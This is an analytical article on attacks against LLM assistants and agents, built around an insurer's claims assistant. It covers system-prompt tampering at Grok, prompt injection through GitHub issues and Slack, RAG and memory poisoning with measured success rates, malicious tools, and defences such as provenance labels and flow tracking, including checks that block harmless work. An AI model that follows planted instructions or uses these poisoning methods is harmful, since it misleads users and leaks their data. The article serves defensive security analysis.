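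Few people can normally write to a system prompt, but a single edit reaches every user of the assistant. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who asked about a baseball player's salary received an explanation of the claims. These answers stopped within a few hours.

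xAI, which then developed Grok, called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks on its employees' ability to modify the prompt.

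Users discovered an earlier change to Grok's prompt because they could read the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 they noticed an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. Publishing a system prompt helps attackers study its rules, but the extraction studies suggest that many could get the gist anyway. Publication also lets the public notice an unauthorised edit, if the published text is the one in use.

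### User messages

Anyone with an account can write user messages, which normally stop affecting the model when the conversation ends, unless the operator later trains on them. The consequences can last longer if the assistant makes promises or uses tools. In 2023, a customer told a car dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said. Serpa and colleagues recount that the bot then accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and called it legally binding. The message did not change what other customers saw, but the dealership withdrew the bot.

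A user message can also contain text that the user did not write. If a customer of the insurer pastes in an email from a garage, the garage's words arrive in the user's part of the context, where the model gives them more weight than it would give an uploaded file. The harness can record which account sent the message, but that record does not identify who wrote the email.

### Documents and retrieval

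Adding a document to a store does not ensure that the model ever receives it. A typical retrieval program converts the question *q* and each stored text *d* into lists of numbers, *f*(*q*) and *f*(*d*), and compares them:

sim(*q*, *d*) = *f*(*q*) · *f*(*d*) / (‖*f*(*q*)‖ ‖*f*(*d*)‖)

The retriever passes only the *k* texts with the highest scores to the model. Suppose an insurer's assistant retrieves three passages, and a customer asks whether the policy covers hail damage. If three policy clauses score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74, an uploaded bill that scores 0.41 has no effect on the answer. A planted text about hail that scores 0.80 would displace the third clause, but the model would still receive the other two.

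*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states the requirement formally. If *D*′ is the store after the attack and *R*<sub>k</sub>(*q*, *D*′) is the set of texts that the system retrieves for question *q*, a planted text *p* can work only if

*p* ∈ *R*<sub>k</sub>(*q*, *D*′)

An attacker's text must resemble the expected question closely enough for the program to retrieve it, and must also lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. This resemblance can reveal that a text was planted, because genuine documents usually cover a wider subject and overlap less with any one question. The study proposes filtering retrieved texts on this basis before they reach the model.

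*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker could meet both requirements with very few texts. Its attack added five texts per target question to a store of 2,681,468 texts, or about 0.0002% of the total. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. The store's size offered little protection because the planted texts had to compete only with passages about the same question.

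*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that this attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among those the system retrieves. If an assistant retrieves five passages and two of them contain the right answer, the attacker must supply the other three. An insurer that explains hail cover in many documents is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one that mentions it in a single clause. Some stronger methods calculate the most effective wording, but they require the weights of the retriever and the language model as well as the contents of the store. An outsider who can only upload files rarely has any of these.

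Newer models remain vulnerable, though results vary widely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemMorph*, tested passages made with the PoisonedRAG method on ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They planted the passages in an agent's memory, which the agent searches much like a document store. They wanted the agent to choose a dangerous tool, such as one that shuts down a server, when it should have investigated first. The agents retrieved at least one planted passage on about 80% of tasks, but chose the dangerous tool on 17% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the test.

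The planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* lead the model to a false answer, but a document can also carry instructions. Serpa and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public Slack channel made Slack's AI assistant leak data from a victim's private channels. A filter that looks for commands might catch such a message, but would probably miss a false sentence about what a policy covers.

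The insurer can stop a planted file from reaching other customers by having the assistant search only the insurer's own policies and the current customer's uploads. This restriction also limits what customers can read. If the assistant searched everybody's files, a customer could ask about a neighbour's repair bill and receive passages from it without permission to open the file.

### Memory

An intruder with write access to the insurer's memory database could insert an entry word for word. A customer can only mention something in a conversation, which the assistant may then record. In the access matrix, the intruder has {write} under the memory, while the customer has only {query} under the assistant and gets derived access to the memory. The customer also has less control over what is stored, because memory software commonly has a model summarise or rewrite each item first. If the customer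 supplies text *x*, the store receives *W*(*x*), where *W* is the rewriting step.

Zhang and colleagues tested both channels with their own attack, which placed three records in a memory that held 300 genuine ones. The records read like a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy, and all favoured the dangerous tool. When the team inserted the records directly, agents chose that tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Delivering them through conversation lowered the success rate by only about 10 percentage points on average.

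The difference was small partly because the attacker had prepared for the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could test each record in advance and had a copy of the memory software's instructions. Having a copy is realistic for open-source agents but less so for proprietary ones. A less carefully prepared version of the attack succeeded on 52.8% of tasks when the team inserted the records directly, but on only 16.8% through conversation. Write access to the store helps an attacker much more if they don't know how the software rewrites entries.

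Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied ordinary users who have no access to the store. Their agent answered questions about patients' records and had one memory for all hospital staff. The attacker tried to make it remember that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, so that a later question from a colleague would return the wrong person's data. Earlier work had reported success rates above 70% for this kind of attack, but mostly with little or nothing else in the memory. Sunil and colleagues added six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient, and also varied how many memories the agent retrieved for each question:

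| Legitimate memories at the start | Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent retrieved three memories, six genuine entries nearly stopped the attack because they competed with the planted ones for those three places. Increasing the attacker's messages from two to four made no significant difference. When the agent retrieved more memories, the planted entries were among them again. With six genuine and four planted entries, an agent that retrieves ten memories probably receives everything in the store.

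The attack also failed in different ways on the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the planted instruction reached only about a quarter of the later questions. With Llama, it reached nearly all of them, but the model followed the genuine examples instead. A low success rate therefore doesn't mean that the memory is free of planted entries, which could still take effect if the settings change.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in real hospitals, whose systems hold millions of records. Their experiment is too narrow to establish this, since it used one pair of patients and one question. *MemMorph* also suggests that a large store does not by itself prevent such attacks. Its attack still succeeded on 43.1% of tasks when the number of genuine records grew from 300 to 2,000 and the three planted records stayed the same. However, the planted records were written to match the questions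 that users were likely to ask, whereas the hospital attacker's messages mentioned a second patient number that the victim's question did not contain.

Whether users share a memory determines who is harmed when it is poisoned. Each of the insurer's customers has a separate memory, so a customer who plants a false entry affects only their own conversations. But the attacker may be someone other than the customer. If the assistant reads a garage's repair bill and saves a sentence from it, the garage has influenced that customer's memory without using the assistant.

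### Tool descriptions, code and results

Control of a tool's description, control of its code and control of its results are different kinds of access. The description goes into the context and affects whether the agent chooses the tool. The code runs outside the model. The results go into the context after the tool runs.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a running tool normally sees the user's message and the agent's history only if the agent passes them to it. However, the tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, which may hold the agent's memory, its documents and the user's passwords. Malicious code in the tool can read or alter these files without persuading the model of anything. An attacker who controls only the tool's description has to work through the model, perhaps by getting it to pass private data to the tool as an argument.

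Malicious descriptions can be effective, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues tried two earlier methods that hide instructions in descriptions, and these made agents choose the dangerous tool in 3% to 66% of tasks. Their own memory attack did better on almost every model and test, but they designed it for this purpose, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

The text a tool returns may come from someone the tool's developer doesn't know. Serpa and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a programmer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues on a GitHub project. One issue contained hidden instructions that led the assistant to publish data from the programmer's private repository. The attacker did not need to change the tool, because anybody could write an issue for it to fetch. Similarly, if the insurer's refund tool returned the payment reference that a customer had typed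 into a form, that customer would control part of the tool's results.

An installed skill can supply both instructions for the model's context and code for the computer to run. Ruan and colleagues point out that a poisoned skill may do its advertised job while hiding a harmful action or a trigger. Users often get skills and tools from public directories, one of which had collected more than 934,000 of them within months of its launch, according to *MalTool*. When Hu, Jia and colleagues tested existing scanners on thousands of tools with malicious code, the scanners missed many of these tools and also flagged many harmless ones. Scanning the code is impossible if the developer offers the tool only as a remote service.

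### Marking, removing and checking

One common precaution is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. Alpay and Alpay compared this with removing the text that the model should not use. In one test, the context included another customer's record with a secret code in it. In another, a tool result asked the agent to take a forbidden action. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in 16 trials each:

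| Control | Leaked the other customer's code | Requested the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 9 | 11 |
| Removing other customers' records | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden actions from tool results | 3 | 0 |

Each kind of removal stopped the attack it was meant for and did nothing against the other. Neither lowered the study's simple measure of usefulness on harmless tasks, which was 0.361 without any control. The markers lowered it slightly, to 0.335. The two models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow markers more reliably. The rise in leaks from 3 to 9 could be partly due to chance. Removal worked so well partly because the software could identify exactly which records and actions to remove.

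A harness can also check an action after the model has requested it. The chance that a forbidden action takes place is then

*P*(executed) = *P*(requested) × *P*(check misses it | requested)

A reliable check can keep this low even if injections often fool the model. The check needs some basis for deciding which requests to refuse, such as a record of where the information behind a request came from.

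Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, attach such a record to every statement in an agent's memory. Each statement *c* gets a kind κ(*c*), which ranges from a mere description through attributes, preferences and rules to a permission. Its authority α(*c*) is the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish. The agent may use the statement only up to the lower of the two levels:

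λ(*c*) = min(κ(*c*), α(*c*))

An uploaded repair bill might include a sentence allowing the customer to receive refunds without an inspection. The sentence is labelled with the kind "permission", but an uploaded file only has enough authority to provide descriptions. The assistant can therefore report the sentence but cannot use it as a reason to pay a refund. A scope label also records whom the source can make decisions for, so that one user's instructions do not bind another.

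These labels reduced the success rate of a set of memory attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7% to 2.6%. They also improved the agent's recall of things that users had explicitly asked it to remember, from 75.9% to 86.3%. A simpler defence, which withheld everything from outside sources, reduced the attack success rate to a similar 2.7%, but recall fell to 9.6%. Users often ask an assistant to remember something while showing it a document, and the simpler defence discarded their requests along with the document's text.

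Li and colleagues also ran the attack on a shared hospital memory, using GPT-4o-mini. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the targeted questions, but the check blocked all of these requests before the code ran. Without the scope label, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory also prevented all the attacks, but it blocked 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for the labels.

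The labels work only if the harness correctly records how each piece of text arrived. They also fail if an attacker persuades a user to ask the assistant to remember a claim, because the claim then carries the user's authority. The labels don't stop false statements that need no special authority, such as a wrong opening time on a web page, because these are accurately recorded as what the page said.

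Judging memories by their content is less dependable. Sunil and colleagues had a model help score how trustworthy each new entry was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries that reached this stage, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave each accepted entry a perfect score, although 54 of them were malicious.

Ruan and colleagues combined controls on the context with controls on actions, and had a language model revise them repeatedly after studying failed cases. The attacks that still succeeded varied by source:

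| What the attacker controls | Attack success |
|---|---|
| User's task | 15.4% |
| External content or tool results | 1.0% |
| Memory | 6.7% |
| Installed skill | 10.2% |

Handwritten defences let through 13% to 66% of attacks. Agents lost little usefulness under the revised defences, completing 91.9% to 95.0% of ordinary tasks. Under memory attacks, the share of legitimate work they completed rose from 56% to 86%. Attacks through the user's own messages were the hardest to stop, probably because an agent is supposed to do what its user asks, and a correct label on the message would show only that the user wrote it.

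## How access to one component becomes access to another

Drawing the system as a directed graph helps to find derived access, such as the influence of the insurer's customers over its training set. Each component is a point, and an edge (an arrow) runs from *c* to *d* if the contents of *c* can directly affect the contents of *d*. At the insurer, one edge runs from the logs to the training set and another from the training set to the weights.

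Let *W* be the set of components that an attacker can write to, and *R* the set that the attacker can read. Let *c* ⇝ *d* mean that *d* can be reached from *c* by following zero or more edges. Two larger sets then describe how far the attacker's access might extend:

*W*<sup>∗</sup> = {*d* : *c* ⇝ *d* for some *c* in *W*}

*R*<sup>∗</sup> = {*c* : *c* ⇝ *r* for some *r* in *R*}

The write closure, *W*<sup>∗</sup>, contains every component the attacker might influence. The read closure, *R*<sup>∗</sup>, contains every component the attacker might learn something about. A query contributes to both, since the attacker writes a message and reads a reply.

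### Access rights and information flow

The idea comes from work on conventional computer systems. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access controls governed only immediate access to an object, not the indirect paths that a set of permissions creates. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, it may in effect copy *a* into *c*, so a consistent policy must either permit that flow or forbid one of the steps. Denning also noted that in a system modeled by an access matrix, it may be impossible in general to decide whether a right will leak to a given process. With a fixed set of edges the question is easy, because a program can start from *W*, follow the edges and list everything it reaches.

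The answer is an upper bound and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a check that rejects a program if any statement in it specifies a forbidden flow, even if that statement can never run. The paper's example program copies a secret only if a variable is both zero and not zero, so it never copies the secret, but the check still rejects it. Similarly, a component can be in *W*<sup>∗</sup> even if nothing the attacker writes ever noticeably affects it.

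The bound holds only if the graph includes every edge. Denning left out covert channels, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. A graph of the insurer's assistant would have a similar gap if it omitted the time each reply takes.

### What a customer can influence

Suppose that each of the insurer's customers has a separate memory, and that the assistant searches only the company's policies and the current customer's uploads. The main edges are then as follows:

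| From | Directly into |
|---|---|
| A customer's messages, uploads and memory | That customer's context |
| System prompt and policy documents | Every customer's context |
| A customer's context, and the deployed weights | The model's output for that customer |
| The model's output | Refund requests, the customer's memory and, through the output filter, the reply |
| Results of refund requests | That customer's context |
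| Messages and replies | Logs |
| Logs | Training set, once a month |
| Training set, training code and base model | Deployed weights |

The customer can write messages and upload files. Edges lead from these to the context, the model's output, refund requests, the customer's own memory and the logs. Monthly retraining extends the path to the training set and the weights. Since the weights affect everyone's answers, *W*<sup>∗</sup> also includes the model's replies to every other customer, as well as those customers' refund requests and memories.

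If the company removes the edge from the logs to the training set, the weights and everything that belongs to other customers drop out of *W*<sup>∗</sup>. The customer might still trick the assistant into paying a false claim, but could no longer affect what it tells a neighbour. The table shows both closures before and after the change:

| Component | *W*<sup>∗</sup> with retraining | *W*<sup>∗</sup> without | *R*<sup>∗</sup> with retraining | *R*<sup>∗</sup> without |
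|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own context, memory and refund requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training set and deployed weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other customers' messages | No | No | Yes | No |
| Other customers' memories and replies | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| System prompt and policy documents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training code and base model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

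The "without" columns describe a system that never trained on its logs. If the company stops training on them after a year, that year's chats are still in the training set and have already affected the weights. To undo their influence, it would have to delete them and fine-tune again from a clean copy of the base model.

People can also create edges. If the insurer's staff rewrote the system prompt after reading complaints in the logs, the prompt would belong in *W*<sup>∗</sup> too, even though no program connects the logs to the prompt.

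In many real systems, users' conversations become training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the developers it studied train on chats by default, and that some do not let users opt out. This can also happen much faster than in the insurer's monthly cycle. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, says it turns users' interactions with its Composer model into a training signal and produces a new version every five hours. An attacker who could influence that signal might be able to attempt an attack, query the new version and adjust the attack several times a day.

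### What a customer can learn

The customer reads only replies, but *R*<sup>∗</sup> includes nearly the whole system. A reply may contain traces of the system prompt, the policy documents and the weights. With monthly retraining, it may also contain traces of what other customers wrote in earlier months.

A model's replies usually expose only a limited part of its training set. Models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it word for word, but a customer cannot ask for the tenth record in the file. Which records come out depends on what the model memorised and on whether the customer finds a prompt that elicits it. Duddu and colleagues review earlier work which found that models memorise unusual records more than typical ones, so a person whose record mentions a rare illness may be at greater risk of exposure than one whose record mentions a cracked windscreen.

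The size of a model also limits how much of its training text it can store. If a developer trains on 20 tokens per weight and stores each weight in 16 bits, the model has 16/20 = 0.8 bits of storage per token, which is too little to keep most of the text word for word. This limit doesn't protect the insurer's customers. If the company fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens of chats, the model would have 700 weights for every token.

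An attacker can also learn from what a system does not do. Denning's example is a program that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* started at 1 and is still 1 afterwards, an observer knows that *a* was not 0, although the program never copied *a*. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same effect in an attack on personal assistants. The attacker mixes genuine and invented records about someone and asks the assistant to clean up the list. The assistant refuses to delete the genuine ones, so the attacker learns private facts that the assistant never wrote down.

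### What makes an edge narrower

An edge shows that influence is possible, but the amount that gets through can be very small. For the path from a customer's messages to the training set, a rough estimate is

*m* = *n* · *s* · *f*

where *n* is the number of messages that the rate limit allows, *s* is the share of logged messages that the company samples for training, and *f* is the share of those that pass its filters. If a customer may send 3,000 messages a month, the company samples one in ten, and half of the customer's sampled messages pass the filters, 150 reach the training set. The fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed between 90 and about 1,000 poisoned examples, so 150 might be enough for a behaviour that is easy to teach but not for a harder one.

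Some of these factors are more dependable than others. The attacker can raise *n* by opening more accounts and *f* by rewording messages until they look ordinary, but rewording cannot raise *s* if the sampling is random. The attacker also has little direct control over the reply in each example, which the model learns to give, and has to steer the assistant into writing it. Dilution among other customers' chats is weaker protection than it seems, because the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the amount of clean data.

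Human review works best on connections between components that carry little traffic. An employee can examine every refund above a certain amount, but nobody can read all the logs with the same care. A reviewer who sees only the forged repair bill that the assistant saw may make the same mistake.

An attacker's read access through replies depends on how much information each reply can carry. A bare "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit, so 20 such replies could be enough to identify one of the million six-digit codes. Restricting the form of the reply therefore helps most when the company also limits the number of questions. If the company prevents questions about the code altogether, the attacker can't learn it this way.

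Narrowing an edge also does little good if a wider path leads to the same component. If the insurer filtered its logs carefully but a separate program copied customers' uploads into the training set, an attacker would use the uploads. Removing a component from *W*<sup>∗</sup> requires cutting every path to it.

### Attackers who work together

When two attackers pool their access, their combined write closure is the union of their separate write closures, and the same holds for their read closures. They cannot reach any component that neither could reach alone, but they can carry information from anything one can read to anything the other can write. For example, the contractor who labels the insurer's old chats might notice which excuses persuade the assistant and pass them to a customer who wants a refund.

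Collusion can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Duddu and colleagues studied cases in which one attack produces something that another attack needs. For example, an attacker looking for an input that a model misclassifies may send thousands of queries and discard most of the answers. Someone who wants to train a surrogate model could buy those answers instead of paying for new queries.

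In 28 papers, poisoning during training helped a later attack, and in 12, one attack on a finished model helped another. For instance, an attacker can use records found by membership inference to build a better surrogate, which then helps with evasion and several privacy attacks.

In one experiment, an attacker reconstructed some of a model's training photographs and gave them to a second attacker, who wanted to know the proportion of men and women in the training data. The second attacker trained 128 small models on data with known proportions and used their behaviour to decide between two possibilities for the target. One was an even split and the other was a ratio of 0.1 or 0.9. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares the second attacker's accuracy using only unrelated photographs with the accuracy after replacing three quarters of them with reconstructions:

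| Dataset of faces | Alternative to an even split | Unrelated photographs | With reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.9 | 63.44% | 87.66% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 60.47% | 71.09% |
| UTKFace | 0.9 | 60.31% | 75.31% |
| UTKFace | 0.1 | 62.66% | about 76% |

The first attacker in this experiment needed more than query access. Duddu and colleagues assumed that it could see the model's gradients, as a participant in federated learning might. A customer of the insurer could not supply such reconstructions.

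Another of their experiments is closer to a customer's position, because both attackers could only query the target. One attacker made surrogate copies of the target, and the other used the copies to infer whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the training data. On CelebA, the inference was 70% accurate with models trained independently of the target and 99% accurate with copies that had the same architecture.

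Reconstructed records improved membership inference when they replaced half of the attacker's data, but the improvement was smaller when they replaced three quarters. Duddu and colleagues suspect that errors in the reconstructions add up. Poisoning by one attacker did not make a model easier for another to copy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the copy's agreement with the original fell from about 67% to 40%. But the poisoning also cut the original's own accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the second attacker was copying a badly damaged model.

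The method for predicting which attacks help each other relies on correlations reported in earlier work, and it was tested on only five new pairs, all with image classifiers. The paper describes it as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. An attacker who already has the relevant access does not need to collude.

### Tracking flows in agents

Software can build a graph of this kind while an agent works and use it to stop dangerous actions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that records each exchange among users, agents, tools and databases as an edge. SEAgent blocks a sensitive tool call if a path leads to it from an untrusted source. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against hidden instructions, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.14% to 0%.

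SEAgent also blocked two harmless tasks in another test. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. There was a path from an untrusted source to these actions, but no attack. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in practice. That would stop the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also hide a path that an attacker could use.

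Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measured how much ordinary work such blocking can cost. Their system examines each tool call just before it runs. One check looks for paths to the call from untrusted or secret data and finds the cheapest way to cut them, which may mean blocking the call. Another check asks whether the call's effects fall within what the user's request authorised. The table shows the results on a sample of AgentDojo tasks with Qwen-3.8-27B, an open-weight model:

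| Checks in use | Attack success | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authorisation only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

Cutting every suspicious path stopped the attacks but also stopped most of the useful work. An agent that answers email has to let strangers' messages affect what it does, so many of its legitimate actions lie in some stranger's write closure. The full system avoids much of this loss: if the user's request authorises a call, the system allows it even when the path check would block it. The formal guarantee about cut paths therefore does not cover every call in the tests. The authorisation check alone prevented all the attacks in this sample, and Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated additional security benefit.

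On the complete AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-5.6-luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective group of attacks from 100% to 8.1%. The score on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 72.1%. PACE was less effective on InjecAgent, another benchmark, where it reduced the success rate of one group of attacks from 50.5% to 30.8% with the same model. In a smaller test, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded against none of 30 targets, compared with 21 without it.

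Flow tracking can protect secrets as well as actions. Shim and colleagues attach ownership labels to private records and have a program outside the model's context check everything the agent writes or shares. In one attack, someone asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent discloses private facts as if this were ordinary office work. The checks reduced the share of private items leaked this way from 52.2% to 0.5%. With the checks, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. The study does not cover prompt injection, where an attacker can also plant instructions.

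These systems can track a file or an account number more reliably than an idea. PACE recognises some re-encoded secrets, but not a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. Determining which input caused an action is so hard that *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) assigns the task to an idealised oracle, which real defences can only approximate.

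*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) estimates how untrusted content influences later memories in agents that save summaries of what they read. It links each new memory to the older ones and weights each link by how strongly the older memory influenced the new one. A summary is labeled "untrusted" if every link on a path back to an untrusted source has a weight above a threshold. In a simulation where the estimated influence weakened with each rewriting, a threshold of 0.30 was low enough to label a summary one step from the source, but labeling one five steps away required 0.10. Lowering the threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted, so the agent may refuse legitimate actions that depend on them.

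## What "black-box", "direct" and "internal" leave unsaid

Researchers use "black-box", "direct" and "internal" in several senses, which imply different abilities for an attacker. Suppose a security review of the insurer's claims assistant concludes that customers have "black-box access" to the model and "no direct access" to its "internal" memory. A reader could not tell from this whether customers see probabilities, know which base model the company uses, or can get the assistant to remember something false.

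### Black, grey and white boxes

"Black box" was already causing confusion when Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reviewed research on inputs designed to fool models. Goodfellow defined it as having no information about the model, but observed that many papers using the term allowed some information, in differing amounts. According to the review, authors should state whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm, the architecture or the weights, whether the attacker can send test inputs, and whether the replies include probabilities or only a class. These details all concern what the attacker knows or sees. Goodfellow was discussing attacks on finished models, so did not need to ask whether the attacker could change the training data or the weights, but later authors have applied the same labels to attackers who can.

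Vassilev and colleagues at NIST also define the labels by knowledge, and their black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the interface returns. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, give their black-box attacker much more. They write the training of a target model *h* as

*h* ← train(ℋ, *X*, *Y*, *r*)

where ℋ is the architecture, *X* and *Y* are the training examples and their labels, and *r* is the randomness used in training. A white-box attacker gets everything in this line, including the finished weights. A black-box attacker gets the training procedure and the architecture, but not *r* or the weights. Tramèr and colleagues include the procedure so that the attacker knows about any defence built into the training. They also distinguish "interactive" black-box attackers, who can query the target, from "non-interactive" ones, who can't.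 In their experiments the black-box attackers had the target's training data as well, which made them slightly stronger than the definition.

Salem and colleagues define black-box access by the query oracle described earlier. They would describe an attacker who also knows the architecture as grey-box. The same person can therefore be a black-box attacker in one paper and a grey-box attacker in another:

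| Black-box attacker according to | Knows the architecture | Knows the training procedure | Can query the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Tramèr and colleagues, non-interactive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tramèr and colleagues, interactive | Yes | Yes | Yes, for labels |
| Salem and colleagues | Not from the oracle | Specified separately | Yes |

None of these definitions specifies what the attacker can write. Salem and colleagues allow for an attacker who chooses part of the training data, but they treat this as part of how the dataset is selected, separate from access to the model. Someone who wrote a tenth of the training set and can only query the trained model is still a black-box attacker in their scheme. Their paper specifies both things, but a reader who sees only the label quoted elsewhere won't learn about the attacker's control over the training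 data. The thief with the upload-only password may know nothing about the insurer's model, which is the mark of a black-box attacker, but can still replace it.

### Ranking attackers by their information

In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) replace colour labels such as "black-box" with a more exact comparison. They study attacks on image classifiers and represent each piece of an attacker's information by an "information extraction oracle", which takes a query and returns information. An oracle can represent a running model or a fixed fact, such as the architecture. It can also track its own state, such as the number of queries left.

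One oracle dominates another if an attacker who has its output can always compute the other's output in a reasonable time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum write *O*<sub>L</sub> ⊏ *O*<sub>S</sub> to mean that an oracle returning scores dominates one returning labels. An attacker with the scores can find the label by picking the class with the highest score. The reverse fails because two models can agree on the label of every image but give different scores to one image, and an attacker who sees only labels could not tell these models apart.

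Similarly, knowing the exact architecture dominates having a list of possible architectures that includes the right one. The weights dominate both the scores and the architecture, since an attacker who has the weights can run the model and see how it is built. The exact weights generally can't be recovered from the scores and the architecture, because many different sets of weights can agree with any finite number of answers. Model extraction can still produce a good approximation, but domination requires an exact result.

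Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw these relations as Hasse diagrams, in which lines connect each oracle to the ones immediately above it. They draw separate diagrams for information about the model, the data, the training and any defences. In the model diagram, the weights are at the top, and the combination of scores and exact architecture is below them. The diagram forks below that combination, so some attackers are neither above nor below each other.

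Two fraudsters who want to fool the insurer's damage classifier could both be grey-box attackers but know different things. One sees the probabilities for all three classes, but knows only that the company uses one of five popular architectures. The other sees only labels, but learned the exact architecture from a talk by one of the company's engineers. The fraudster who knows the architecture can't work out the probabilities, for the reason given above. The fraudster who sees the probabilities may be able to rule out some architectures but can't always identify the right one, since two architectures can compute the same function, for example if one has an extra layer that passes its input on unchanged. Neither fraudster has strictly more information than the other, so "grey-box" does not indicate which of them is the greater threat.

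The two versions of a published attack called AEG form another such pair. In the first, the attacker knows the exact architecture and has data similar to the target's training data. In the second, the attacker has the training data itself but only a list of possible architectures. Against ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the first version caused errors on 87.0% of images and the second on 97.3%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the 87.0% unreliable because the original paper didn't report how often that model erred on unaltered images. If the difference is real, having the training data helped the attacker more in this case than knowing the exact architecture.

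### What each kind of information was worth

To see how information affects success, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, most of them from 2022 or later, and compared results from a smaller selection. Raw error rates can flatter an attack, because a poor classifier makes many mistakes without any attacker. They therefore also calculated a score from the error rate on attacked images, ξ, and the error rate on ordinary ones, ξ<sub>0</sub>:

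score = ξ<sup>2</sup> − ξ<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

For example, one attack raised a classifier's error rate from 25.78% to 64.17%, which gives a score of 0.6417<sup>2</sup> − 0.2578<sup>2</sup> = 0.345. A score of zero means the attack caused no more errors than ordinary images.

The following error rates are for undefended classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| What the attacker has | Average error rate caused |
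|---|---|
| Queries that return labels | 99.5% |
| Queries that return scores | 98.5% |
| Weights | 97.1% and 100% (two attacks) |
| No queries, but the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures | 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5% (three attacks) |

The labels-only attack did slightly better than the one with scores, although access to scores dominates access to labels. This can happen because the ordering compares what attackers could achieve with the best possible method, while the table shows what particular methods achieved. The attacks also changed the images in different ways and by different amounts, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Fenaux and Kerschbaum left out a fourth attack without queries, which caused errors on only 19.1% of images for the one model with a result.

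They conclude that attacking without queries may be easier than researchers had thought, provided the attacker has other information. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack averaged 92.6%, about seven points below the best attack that used the weights. An attack that used unrelated data instead of the training data reached 47.2%, but it had a single, custom-built target, so the quality of the data may not explain the whole difference. By contrast, an attacker who already has the weights gains little from the training data or procedure.

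The survey also found that most attacks that don't query the target rely on knowing its training procedure, which the attacker uses to build a surrogate model. Most of the papers do not list this knowledge as an assumption. A company that read "no access to the target" in such a paper might not realise that keeping its training procedure secret could make the attack harder.

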